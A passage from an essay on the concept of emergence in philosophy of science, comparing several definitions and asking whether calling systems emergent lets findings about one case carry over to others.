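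None of the four definitions captures the common use of "emergent" to mean that nobody is in charge. In the discussion of *Is Emergence Magic?*, one reader complained about writers who call a termite mound emergent but not a computer, although both have properties that their parts lack. The answers in the first two columns are also the same for a city segregated by courts and lenders and a city segregated by individual moves, although a historian would most want to know about that difference.

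Another reader in that discussion said that the word covers a range of concepts, some much more plausible than others, and that critics often attack it as if it were one concept. Butterfield gives a further reason for the disagreement in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, which is that philosophers disagree about what counts as an explanation and therefore about when one theory reduces another.

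### What one case teaches about another

A useful category lets people learn about one member by studying another. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of pure gold knows it for all the others. *Emergence Spirals* suggests that emergence can do something similar, because a pattern that recurs in different fields lets people make predictions by analogy.

How much we learn from calling something emergent depends on the definition. In the broad sense, calling liquidity and pain emergent means only that no molecule is liquid and no neuron is in pain. Wimsatt's test is slightly more informative because it directs researchers to how the parts are arranged and interact. Bedau's definition helps researchers choose a method. If a glider's appearance from a random start is weakly emergent, looking for a formula to predict it will probably waste time, and the same may be true of a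 flock. But researchers can't infer what either simulation will show from the fact that both require one.

Results do carry over within narrower groups. A physicist who measures the critical exponent of one magnet can predict the same exponent for any other system in its universality class, but not for a magnet outside that class, even though that magnet's magnetism is just as emergent. Granovetter suggested that his model of riots could also apply to strikes, rumours and the spread of new products. It could apply to them because people in each case may act once enough others have, not because the outcomes are emergent.

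Analogies can fail even between cases that look alike. Golden shiners, for example, seem to line up without the direction-matching rule that Reynolds gave his simulated birds.

The best argument that emergence is a single kind comes from the feature Carroll and Parola use to define it, which is that one can discard most of the information about a system and still predict its large-scale behaviour. Planets, fluids and gliders all have this feature. Carroll says he doesn't know whether almost any laws of physics would produce such systems or whether ours are unusual. A theorem about when such predictions are possible would apply to every system of this type, whatever it was made of. Researchers who knew that a system was emergent would then know something general about it before they had studied its parts.
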